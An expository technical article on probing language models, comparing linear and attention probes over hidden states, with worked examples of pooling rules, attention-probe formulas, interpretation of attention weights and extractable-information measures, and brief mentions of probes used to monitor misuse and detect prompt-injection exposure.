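# Attention probes and linear probes for reading a language model's internal state

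## What a probe reads: hidden states, linear probes and fixed pooling

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they carry. Training adjusts only the probe's parameters and leaves the network unchanged. If a probe can predict, from a language model's activations alone, whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack, the activations carry some information about that property. Probes began as a research tool and are now also used for monitoring, because a deployed model produces its activations anyway and a probe adds almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes Google deployed against cyber misuse of its Gemini models.

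In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes for image networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one activation vector, or in a fixed average of several. An attention probe also learns how much each word in a text should count. Attention probes sometimes score higher, though explaining the difference is harder than measuring it.

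### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe, each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. At position $i$, each of its attention heads gives a weight to every position up to and including $i$, takes a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the vector at $i$. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately, and again adds its output to what was there before:

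$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention}_i^{l} + \text{feedforward}_i^{l}$$

Both blocks add their output to the vector at each position, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Its value for token $i$ at layer $l$, $x_i^l$, is a hidden state.

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and produces a hidden state of 8,192 numbers for each token at each layer, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces 80,000 hidden states. Most probes use a single layer, which still leaves 1,000 vectors from which to predict one label.

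The models that generate text are causal, meaning that a hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In "the film was not good", the hidden state at "good" can carry the negation, while the one at "film" cannot. Later positions can draw on more of the text but don't necessarily hold all of it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that each hidden state contains context from the tokens before it in a compressed and filtered form, and that pooling over the sequence can recover signal that no single position keeps.

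### How researchers train and score a probe

To build a probe for sentiment, a researcher collects positive and negative sentences, runs the frozen model over them, stores the hidden states from a chosen layer and fits a classifier that predicts the label. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out sentences that were not used for fitting. The layer should also be chosen without the test set, since trying eighty layers on it and reporting the best would inflate the result. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts and tested on each part a probe fitted on the other four.

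Accuracy, the share of examples the probe labels correctly, means little without a chance level to compare it with. Guessing gives 50% on two equally common labels and 25% on four. When labels are unequally common, always choosing the most common one can score much higher. If nine texts in ten are harmless, a classifier that always answers "harmless" reaches 90%. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, which can't be determined from the score alone. The score depends on the probe, the model and the data used for each, so comparing two probes is informative only if the rest stays fixed.

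Most probes for yes-or-no properties output a continuous score, and somebody must choose the threshold above which the answer is "yes". The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of negative examples that the probe flags, and the miss rate (or false negative rate) is the share of positive examples that it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. For example, Kramár and colleagues, who expected almost all traffic to be innocent, weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

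AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive example gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. But it can make a probe look better than it would be in practice, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations in which significant harm was at stake. Their attention probe averaged more than 0.95 AUROC on the development datasets, but their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

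### The linear probe

For a single hidden state $x$ with $d$ entries, a linear probe has $d$ weights $w$ and one bias $b$. It computes a score and turns the score into a probability with the logistic function:

$$s = w^\top x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A score of zero gives a probability of one half. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for a label $y$ of 0 or 1 is $-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$. This loss is much larger for a confident wrong answer than for a less confident one. For more than two classes, the probe keeps one set of weights per class and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. On Llama-3.3-70B, a two-class linear probe has 8,193 parameters, compared with the model's 70 billion.

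The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far each state lies along it. The boundary between "yes" and "no" is a flat surface at right angles to that direction. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. An unlucky initialisation therefore can't explain why a linear probe does better at layer 20 than at layer 10. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their architectures from 100 random initialisations and chose among them on validation data, partly because results varied so much between runs, especially for nonlinear probes.

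### Fixed pooling rules

A text has many hidden states but usually only one label, so every probe of a whole text needs a pooling rule to combine the vectors or scores into one. With a fixed rule, the researcher decides in advance how to combine them.

The simplest choice is to read one token and ignore the others. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used the full stop of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." Linear probes on that one hidden state recovered the subject, verb and object with high accuracy, even though those words came earlier. More often, researchers use the last token of the text. In a causal model, only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole text, so *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) treats it as a summary of the prompt. But the model uses that hidden state to predict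 the next token, so it may lack information about properties of the text that have no bearing on that prediction.

Mean pooling averages over all tokens. For a linear probe it makes no difference whether the average comes before or after the scoring, since

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(w^\top x_j + b\right) = w^\top\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j\right) + b$$

This identity is why a mean-pooled linear probe is still a linear probe. It also lets us score each token first and see which words raised the total, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

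With max pooling, unlike mean pooling, a linear probe can give different results depending on whether it scores tokens before or after pooling. The term "max pooling" is used for both operations. McKenzie and colleagues score every token and keep the highest score. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) instead builds a new vector from the largest value in each dimension of the hidden states. For example, suppose two tokens have hidden states (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the probe's weights are (1, 1). Each token scores 3, so the highest score is 3. The dimension-by-dimension maximum is (3, 3), which scores 6 but isn't the hidden state of either token.

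Moving averages are a compromise between taking the mean of the token scores and taking the maximum. One version averages the scores within a sliding window and keeps the highest average. Another, the exponential moving average, updates a running score at each token, giving older tokens geometrically less weight, and keeps the highest running score.

The rules can disagree completely about the same text. Suppose that one token in the middle of a text scores 8, every other token scores −0.05, and the probe answers "yes" above zero. Writing $s_j$ for the score of token $j$:

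| Pooling rule | Formula | Where it assumes the signal sits | Score, 20 tokens | Score, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | Gathered at the end | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ | Spread through the text | 0.35 | −0.04 |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ | In any single token | 8 | 8 |
| Highest rolling mean, window of 10 | $\max_i \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=0}^{9} s_{i+t}$ | In a short passage | 0.76 | 0.76 |
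| Highest exponential moving average, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\max_j e_j$, with $e_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)e_{j-1}$ | In a few neighbouring tokens | 3.98 | 3.98 |

The mean detects the signal in the short text but not in the long one. The maximum detects it in both, but a single abnormally high score in a harmless text would also trigger it, and such a score is more likely in a longer text.

Kramár and colleagues saw both failures on real prompts. Their mean-pooled linear probe missed 99.13% of attacks hidden in very long inputs and raised false alarms on 0.5% of ordinary long prompts. Using an exponential moving average instead cut the misses to 1.73%, but raised the false alarm rate to 13.55% on ordinary long prompts and 75.41% on harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

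No fixed pooling rule works best on every task. McKenzie and colleagues found the last token consistently poor and the mean among the best, and they suggest that judging stakes draws on the whole conversation. The maximum came close on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because particular words indicated the stakes. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, which looked for environmental, social and governance themes, got its best results from the last token for environmental themes and from max pooling for the other two. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of whether models internally register errors in their prompts, tunes the choice, picking the last token or the mean separately for each layer.

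Some comparisons of pooling rules are less fair than they look, because a probe can be fitted under one rule and applied under another. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), max pooling gave a lower held-out AUROC than the last token in every case. But the direction was fitted on last-token hidden states, and the states at other positions can have a different average and spread. The paper concludes only that a direction fitted at the last token does not transfer to scoring every token.

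### Two ways to make a probe more expressive

A probe's expressiveness is the range of functions it can represent. Kramár and colleagues present their probes as a pipeline in which a transformation acts on each token's hidden state and an aggregation step then combines the tokens. In a mean-pooled linear probe, the transformation leaves the hidden states unchanged and the aggregation step averages them. A researcher can make the probe more expressive by enriching either step without changing the other.

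The usual way to enrich the transformation is to insert a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one or more nonlinear layers. Suppose a hidden state contains two features, $a$ and $b$, each either −1 or +1, and the label is whether they agree. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ separates the two cases, but a nonlinear layer with two units can, because $\max(0, a+b) + \max(0, -a-b)$ equals 2 when the features agree and 0 when they differ.

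If $a$ is in one token's hidden state and $b$ is in another's, a network that processes each token separately and then averages the outputs cannot compare them, however large it is. Its result is a sum of one term that depends only on $a$ and another that depends only on $b$. The comparison has to happen in the step that combines tokens. Learned weights address a more common problem, where the signal is in a few tokens whose positions vary from text to text. An attention probe computes each token's weight from its hidden state, so it can give most of the weight to those few tokens while still scoring each token linearly.

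The two steps partly overlap. A nonlinear layer that sets weakly scoring tokens to zero before the average partly selects tokens, and an MLP applied after the average acts on a mixture of all of them. The distinction still matters when comparing a linear probe with an attention probe. The attention probe in McKenzie and colleagues scores each token linearly and learns only the weights, while Kramár and colleagues pass every hidden state through an MLP before the attention step. On Kramár and colleagues' test data, the mean-pooled linear probe had a weighted error of 6.18% and the attention probe 3.53%, but the probes differ in both steps, so the gap does not isolate the effect of attention.

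More capacity per token does not reliably help, either. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect whether an AI agent had met instructions planted in the material it was processing. Linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.964 over four layers, and an MLP with residual connections averaged 0.897. All the probes were trained for ten epochs at one learning rate, which may have suited the small probe better than the large ones. Even so, a larger probe's score is not a safe upper bound on a smaller one's. A larger probe can represent more functions, but with limited data it may still learn a worse one.

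### The argument over simple probes

Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, and found that the error fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last block. The layers can't have added information about the label, because each computes its output from the layer before, and by the data-processing inequality that output can't contain more information about the label than the input did. Instead, the layers rearranged the information until a flat boundary could separate the classes. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's bytes, which contains more information but wouldn't help someone about to meet the lion.

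The main reason to prefer a weak probe is that a strong one can compute the answer itself. With unlimited capacity and data, a probe could classify the photographs from the pixels, and its accuracy would show nothing about what the layers do. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this in a forecasting model that cuts a series of measurements into short patches and treats them as tokens. For constructed properties such as volatility, the accuracy of MLP probes had already levelled off at the embedding, which is only a linear projection of the raw numbers. Linear probes started at about 30 to 42% there, with chance at 25%, and gained between 2.9 and 34.5 percentage points at the feed-forward block. The MLP probes could compute these properties from the embedding, but the linear probes relied on the model to compute them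 first, so their gains showed where in the model that happened.

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found something similar in CLIP, a model that links images with captions. In the early layers, an MLP probe recovered more about spatial relations than a linear probe did, scoring +0.214 on the paper's measure at layer 2, but this advantage was gone by layer 10. The same MLP scored +0.218 when given only a list of the caption's words, so the extra signal in the early layers probably came from the probe itself inferring the relations from vocabulary.

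*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible explanations for cases where only a complex probe succeeds. The model may encode the property in a complicated form, or the probe may be computing it from other features. The second explanation is less plausible when a linear probe succeeds. A linear probe's success also shows that the model's own components can read the property directly, since attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the final prediction all begin by multiplying hidden states by a matrix. However, no probe score can show whether those components do read it.

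*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Belinkov reviews an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that anyone who wants the best estimate of how much information a model has about a property should use the most complex probe available. That is right for measuring information, but a complex probe is the wrong tool for finding out what the layers have made easy to read. Linear probes, like more complex ones, can also pick up a correlated feature, such as word frequency in place of part of speech, and can succeed on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained digit classifier cut probe error from 8% to 2%.

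The data-processing inequality holds for the hidden states of all tokens taken together, but not for those at a single position, because attention brings in information from other positions. The last token's hidden state can therefore contain more information about the text at layer 30 than at layer 3, a complication that Alain and Bengio's image classifiers did not have. A linear probe on one token may fail because the information is not linearly readable there or because it is at another token. An MLP on the same hidden state addresses only the first problem. An attention probe with linear scoring addresses the second. This appears to be a milder extension, because it gives the probe access to more tokens without allowing more complex processing of each one.

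When an attention probe beats a linear probe, it may have found an answer that the model had already placed at a few tokens and that a fixed average obscured, or it may have assembled the answer from pieces that the model never put together. The probe can do the second because its attention weights depend on the content of every token, which makes them a nonlinear function of the text, and they are trained on the same labels as the rest of the probe. Extractable information, which measures how far a given family of probes can reduce uncertainty about a property, rises in either case. Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on a matched task with random labels, helps detect memorisation, which is only one way a probe can produce an answer itself.

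## How an attention probe combines tokens

An attention probe reads the same hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as a mean-pooled linear probe and, in its simplest form, has one more parameter vector.

### From hidden states to an output

The simplest attention probe has a single head, which consists of a query vector $q$ and a value vector $v$, each as long as a hidden state. The probe takes the dot product of the query vector with each hidden state to get the token's query score, $q^\top x_j$. A softmax over the whole text then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

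$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q^\top x_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(q^\top x_k)}$$

Only the differences between query scores affect the weights. A token that scores 1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much weight, and a token that scores 5 higher gets about 148 times as much.

The value vector supplies each token's vote, $v^\top x_j$, in the same way that a linear probe scores a token. The probe multiplies each vote by the token's weight and adds the results:

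$$f = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j\, v^\top x_j$$

A logistic function turns this output into a probability. Training adjusts $q$ and $v$ together to predict the label of the whole text, so nobody has to mark which tokens matter. Unlike fitting a linear probe, this training problem is not convex, because the learned weights multiply the learned votes, so different starting points can lead to different probes.

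In 2025 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a version with several heads and a position bias. Each head $h$ has its own query vector, value vector and position weight $m_h$, and the probe adds the outputs of the heads:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{h,j}\, v_h^\top x_j, \qquad \alpha_{h,j} = \frac{\exp(q_h^\top x_j + m_h\, j)}{\sum_{k}\exp(q_h^\top x_k + m_h\, k)}$$

If the label has more than two classes, each head has one value vector per class but still only one query vector. A head that sorts news articles therefore gives each token the same attention weight for "sport" as for "business", and only the token's value differs between the two classes.

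The term $m_h j$ raises or lowers a token's score in proportion to its position. It is a version of ALiBi, a technique that lets transformers favour nearby tokens, in which the probe learns the slope $m_h$. A positive $m_h$ favours the end of the text and a negative one the beginning. The effect grows with the length of the text. With $m_h = 0.01$ and equal query scores, the last token gets 2.7 times the weight of the first in a text of 100 tokens, but about 22,000 times in a text of 1,000.

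Kramár and colleagues first pass each hidden state through an MLP that all heads share, then apply the query and value vectors to its output, $y_j = \text{MLP}(x_j)$. Their formula has no position bias but is otherwise the same. Because of the MLP, a token's vote is no longer linear in its hidden state.

Kramár and colleagues also point out that a monitor can update a head's output each time the model generates a token without recomputing the whole softmax. The output is one sum over tokens divided by another, so the monitor can keep both sums as running totals and add one term to each when a new token arrives.

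### One informative token in a hundred

Suppose that one token in a text of 100 carries evidence for the label. Its vote is 10 and its query score is 8, while the other 99 tokens have votes and query scores of 0. Mean pooling gives an output of 10/100 = 0.1. The attention probe gives the informative token a weight of

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+99} \approx \frac{2981}{3080} \approx 0.968$$

and so produces an output of 9.68. The vote is the same in both cases, and the whole difference comes from how well the query vector separates that token from the rest:

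| Query score of the informative token | Its weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.355 | 3.55 |
| 6 | 0.803 | 8.03 |
| 8 | 0.968 | 9.68 |

The informative token needs a query score of about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99, to get half of the weight. A query that gives an uninformative token a high score can do worse than the mean. If one of the uninformative tokens had a query score of 8 and the informative token had 0, the output would be 0.003.

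### Mean, last token and maximum as special cases

If the query vector is zero and there is no position bias, every token gets the weight $1/n$, and the head is a mean-pooled linear probe with weights $v$. EleutherAI initializes all query vectors to zero, so apart from any position bias, the probe starts out weighting all tokens equally and learns any unequal weighting during training.

As $m_h$ grows, the probe gets closer to reading only the last token. With a zero query vector, each token gets $e^{m_h}$ times the weight of the one before it, so at $m_h = 5$ the last token has 99.3% of the weight. With a nonzero query, $m_h$ may have to be larger to get the same effect, but a large enough position term outweighs any fixed difference between query scores.

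McKenzie and colleagues tested a softmax probe, which weights each token by its own score. It is equivalent to an attention probe whose query vector is a multiple $c$ of its value vector. At $c = 0$ it takes the mean of the token scores, and as $c$ grows it approaches their maximum. When $c$ is positive, the softmax probe always gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, whereas an attention probe with a separate query vector can also pick out tokens with low scores. On McKenzie and colleagues' test datasets, the softmax probe performed slightly better than the attention probe.

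### How large the probe is

For a label with four classes and hidden states of width $d$, a linear probe has $4d$ parameters, leaving out biases. An attention probe with one head has $5d$, from four value vectors and one query vector. On Llama-3.3-70B, where $d$ is 8,192, that is 40,960 parameters instead of 32,768. This small increase lets the probe draw on particular tokens, because the extra 8,192 parameters set the token weights. The class scores computed from each token, before weighting, are still a linear function of its hidden state.

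With eight heads, the attention probe has $40d$ parameters, ten times as many as the linear probe, so size is harder to dismiss as an explanation. But the additional parameters help only if the heads weight the tokens differently. If all eight heads used the same weights, their value vectors would add up to a single set, and the probe would have the same range of outputs as one head.

The attention heads inside a transformer also have a key matrix $W_K$, which transforms each hidden state before the comparison with the query. A probe with a learned query doesn't need one, as *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), a study of probes for image models, shows:

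$$(W_K x_j)^\top q = x_j^\top (W_K^\top q) = x_j^\top u$$

A probe can learn the vector $u = W_K^\top q$ directly instead of learning $W_K$ and $q$ separately. With hidden states of width 768 and twelve heads, this reduces the number of parameters that determine the attention weights from 590,592 to 9,216. But each query must still span the full hidden state. When the study removed the key matrix and restricted each query to its own slice of the hidden state, performance dropped noticeably.

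### What one query cannot compare

A token's query score and vote both depend only on that token's hidden state. The tokens compete for weight in the softmax, but the probe never checks one against another before adding them up. With one head, this rules out some labels altogether. Suppose the probe answers "yes" when its output exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Multiplying both sides by the softmax denominator, which is always positive, gives an equivalent condition:

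$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(q^\top x_j)\,\left(v^\top x_j - \tau\right) > 0$$

Each term in this sum involves a single token. In the earlier example, one token carries feature $a$, another carries feature $b$, and the label is "yes" if they agree. If nothing else in the text varies, the left side has the form $F(a) + G(b)$. For the probe to be right in all four cases, $F(1)+G(1)$ and $F(-1)+G(-1)$ must be positive, and $F(1)+G(-1)$ and $F(-1)+G(1)$ must be zero or negative. But the first two sums and the last two have the same total, so no choice of $q$, $v$ and $\tau$ works. The same holds if each token first passes through an MLP.

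Two heads can solve this case. If both features lie along the same direction, one head can give more weight to the higher value and output roughly $\max(a,b)$, while the other gives more weight to the lower value and outputs roughly $-\min(a,b)$. Their sum is near 0 when the features agree and near 2 when they differ. This compares two summaries of the text after pooling, and it wouldn't reveal which tokens in a long text match each other.

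A probe with full self-attention compares tokens directly. Each token $i$ supplies its own query, and the probe computes a score $(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)$ for every pair, so a text of 100 tokens needs 10,000 scores instead of 100 per head. The pairwise attention probe works this way. Other designs fall in between. SimPool, one of the methods that *Attention, Please!* reviews, computes its single query from the average of all hidden states, so the rest of the text affects each token's weight through the query as well as the softmax. The covariance probes in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* multiply pairs of learned features within each token and average the products over the text. This captures how features vary together across tokens, which neither mean nor attention pooling does.

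A one-head probe has only one query, so it can't compare two distant words itself. If it predicts whether they agree, either the model had already combined them in some hidden state, or the probe picked up a correlated feature. But the probe may itself compute labels that only require a weighted tally, such as whether a review contains more praise than complaint.

### Where the design came from

Accounts of the attention probe's origin differ. EleutherAI traces it to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), the earliest example it knew of, and Kramár and colleagues also credit that paper. Kantamneni and colleagues mainly studied whether sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express a hidden state through a large set of learned features, lead to better probes. In 19.6% of cases, autoencoder probes that pooled over all tokens beat baselines that read only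 the last token. When they added the attention probe to the baselines and let both sides choose between pooled and last-token versions, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, credit earlier work with the attention probe, and the dates and formulas support them. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes to detect statements by Llama 2 that the source text in the prompt did not support. Their attention-pooling probe uses a learned query vector and a softmax to average the hidden states, then applies a logistic classifier to the average. As with mean pooling, scoring the average gives the same result as averaging the scores. The probe therefore differs from the one-head probe that Kantamneni and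 colleagues published more than a year later only in what the value vector is called. CH-Wang and colleagues pooled over the response up to a given token to judge that token, and over the whole response to judge the response.

Attention pooling on frozen language models is older still. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, probed for grammatical and semantic relations between marked stretches of a sentence, such as "eat" and "strawberry ice cream". They used a pooling operator from Lee and colleagues (2017). *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023), which repeats the method, writes the operator as a weighted sum over the word pieces in a stretch, with a separate operator for each stretch when a task has two. Tenney and colleagues let the probe pool only within the marked stretches, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to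 come from the hidden states. The probe also ended in an MLP. It therefore pooled over a few neighbouring tokens that the researchers had marked, whereas a modern attention probe pools over the whole text.

*Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) introduced "attentive probing" for image models, which divide a picture into patches. The label often concerns only some patches, so averaging over all of them mixes in irrelevant ones. The same problem arises when averaging over tokens in text. For MAE, a model trained to reconstruct missing patches, replacing the linear probe with an attentive one raised accuracy from 67.8% to 74.2%. For DINO, whose training already focuses on the main object, accuracy rose only from 77.3% to 77.8%. Because the attentive probe helped MAE much more than DINO, added capacity alone is unlikely to explain MAE's gain.

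Later image probes are much larger. The one in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024) has $2d^2 + d$ parameters in its pooling step, or about 2.1 million at a width of 1,024. At the same width, a one-head attention probe for a yes-or-no label would have 2,048. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) adds a two-layer MLP after the attention step. Results for "attentive probes" in vision may therefore come from far more expressive probes than those used on language models.

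### Reading the attention weights

For a given set of hidden states, the weights and votes together account exactly for a one-head probe's output, since token $j$ contributes its weight times its vote, $\alpha_j v^\top x_j$. The weights alone can mislead. McKenzie and colleagues show both quantities for two prompts given to their probe, which detects high-stakes conversations. In the first, "money" and "launder" had high weights and high votes, and the probe classified the prompt as "high-stakes". In the second, "jammer" had a high vote, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", which had low votes, and the probe classified the prompt as "low-stakes". A map of the weights would highlight "research" and "purposes" but miss "jammer", whose vote favored "high-stakes".

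A token can also affect the output without contributing anything to the sum. If a token has a weight of 0.9 and a vote of 0, removing it and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 would make the output ten times as large. If all tokens have the same vote, the output is the same whatever the weights are, so the weights carry no information about what produced it.

To measure how widely a probe spreads its weights, EleutherAI computed their entropy, $-\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$, for each text and head. It compared this with the entropy of equal weights, $\log n$, and averaged over the test set. A ratio of 1 means the head takes a plain mean, and a ratio near 0 means it puts nearly all its weight on one token. In a text of 100 tokens, a head that divides its weight equally among ten of them has a ratio of 0.5, and the earlier example with one informative token has a ratio of 0.06.

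EleutherAI found that the ratio varied greatly between datasets and generally rose with the number of heads. One possible reason is that all queries start at zero, which gives every token equal weight, and with eight heads contributing to the output, each query may need to move less. Entropy measures only how concentrated the weights are. If the query in the earlier example had singled out an uninformative token, the ratio would still have been 0.06, but the output would have dropped from 9.68 to 0.003.

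Looking at which tokens get the weight can be more informative. On a dataset of biographies, EleutherAI's single-head probe gave high weights to words related to gender. Those words are the right evidence for a probe that predicts gender, but in a probe for occupation, the same weights would suggest that it was relying on a stereotype. The researcher would then need to test it on biographies where gender and occupation aren't correlated.

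A high weight on a word doesn't mean that the word supplied the evidence, because its hidden state also carries context from earlier tokens. High weights on full stops, for example, could mean that the model gathers information about each sentence there, or they could reflect a quirk of the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found such a quirk in a dataset for telling human from AI-written text, where the AI texts ended in a full stop more often and the human texts more often ended in a space. When they ran their linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Inspecting the tokens can suggest such a shortcut, but the researchers had to check the dataset to confirm it.

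The weights also belong to the probe, which researchers train after the model is finished, and they need not resemble the weights in the model's own attention heads. With images, researchers can partly check whether the probe's weights are meaningful, because they know where the labelled object is. *Attention, Please!* found that heads whose weights were more concentrated on the object contributed more to accuracy. Researchers can rarely make this check on text, since no single part of a conversation makes it high-stakes.

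Editing the text tests a word's importance more directly. McKenzie and colleagues gave their probe a question from someone who had used emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, and the probe labelled it high-stakes. When they deleted "emergency", the label changed to low-stakes. This shows that the word mattered, but not which hidden state carried its influence, because deleting a word also changes the hidden states of the tokens after it.

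## How much information a probe can extract

If an attention probe outscores a linear probe on the same hidden states, it seems to recover more information. Two standard measures could make that claim precise. Mutual information includes everything that could be recovered with unlimited computing power, while extractable information includes only what a given family of probes can recover.

### Mutual information and extractable information

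Both measures start from entropy, the uncertainty about a label $Y$ before anyone looks at the hidden states:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A yes-or-no label has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally common, and 0.47 bits if one of them occurs nine times in ten. Let $R$ stand for the hidden states that a probe reads, and $H(Y \mid R)$ for the average uncertainty that remains for someone who sees $R$ and knows the true probability of each label given $R$. The mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

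$$I(R;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

Suppose both answers are equally common, but one of them is 90% likely given a text's hidden states. The hidden states reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

Mutual information takes no account of how hard it is to work out the label from $R$. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, even if decrypting them would take more computation than anyone has. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the reader to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction functions, such as all linear probes on a given layer:

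$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability the probe $f$ assigns to the correct label, so the expectation is the probe's cross-entropy loss in bits. The infimum is the lowest loss that any member of the family reaches or approaches. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest loss without any input. The difference, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$, is the extractable information, or V-information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes it as an observer-relative version of Shannon's measure. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals the mutual information.

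*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) estimates V-usable information by training two models, one with the input and one without, and taking the difference between their losses. For an ordinary classification task, the model without the input only has to learn how common each label is.

A probe can extract much less information about a label than the hidden state contains. Suppose the label is whether two features $a$ and $b$ agree, and the four combinations are equally common. A hidden state containing both features has 1 bit of mutual information with the label. An MLP can extract the full bit, but a linear probe can extract 0 bits, because its best strategy is to ignore both features and give each label a probability of 50%. If a later layer computes the product $ab$ and adds it to the hidden state, a linear probe can extract the full bit too. *Data Checklist*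 (2024) points out that this increase in extractable information doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, since processing adds no mutual information and only makes existing information more usable.

The number of bits a probe extracts depends on its confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose two probes are both right 90% of the time on a balanced yes-or-no label. If one always assigns its answer a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.47 bits and it extracts 0.53. If the other always assigns 99.9%, its mistakes add so much loss that the total is 0.998 bits and it extracts almost nothing. Shrinking a linear probe's weights could correct this overconfidence, so the probe family may still be able to extract 0.53 bits even though this particular probe doesn't.

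### Why a larger family can still do worse

If a family of probes $\mathcal{U}$ contains every function in another family $\mathcal{V}$, its best loss is at least as low as that of $\mathcal{V}$. Xu and colleagues prove this for the loss with and without the input. The information extracted is the difference between these two losses, so $\mathcal{U}$ can in principle extract at least as much as $\mathcal{V}$ when both families have the same best loss without the input. Ordinary probes with a bias meet this condition, because the bias alone can reproduce the label frequencies.

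An attention probe with an output bias and a position bias can reproduce mean pooling exactly and come arbitrarily close to the maximum token score or the last token, so it can extract at least as much information as any of these fixed rules. Without a position bias, this guarantee covers the last token only if something in the hidden states marks it. The guarantee also doesn't cover moving averages, which depend on which tokens are neighbours.

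*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also treats the results of its MLP probes as an upper bound on what a linear probe could extract, because a linear probe is a special case of the MLP. The bound holds for the best possible MLP but not necessarily for a trained one, as in the prompt-injection experiment, where linear probes beat MLPs.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, split a probe's test loss into four parts:

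$$\text{test loss} = H(Y \mid R) + \epsilon_{\text{family}} + \epsilon_{\text{training}} + \epsilon_{\text{test}}$$

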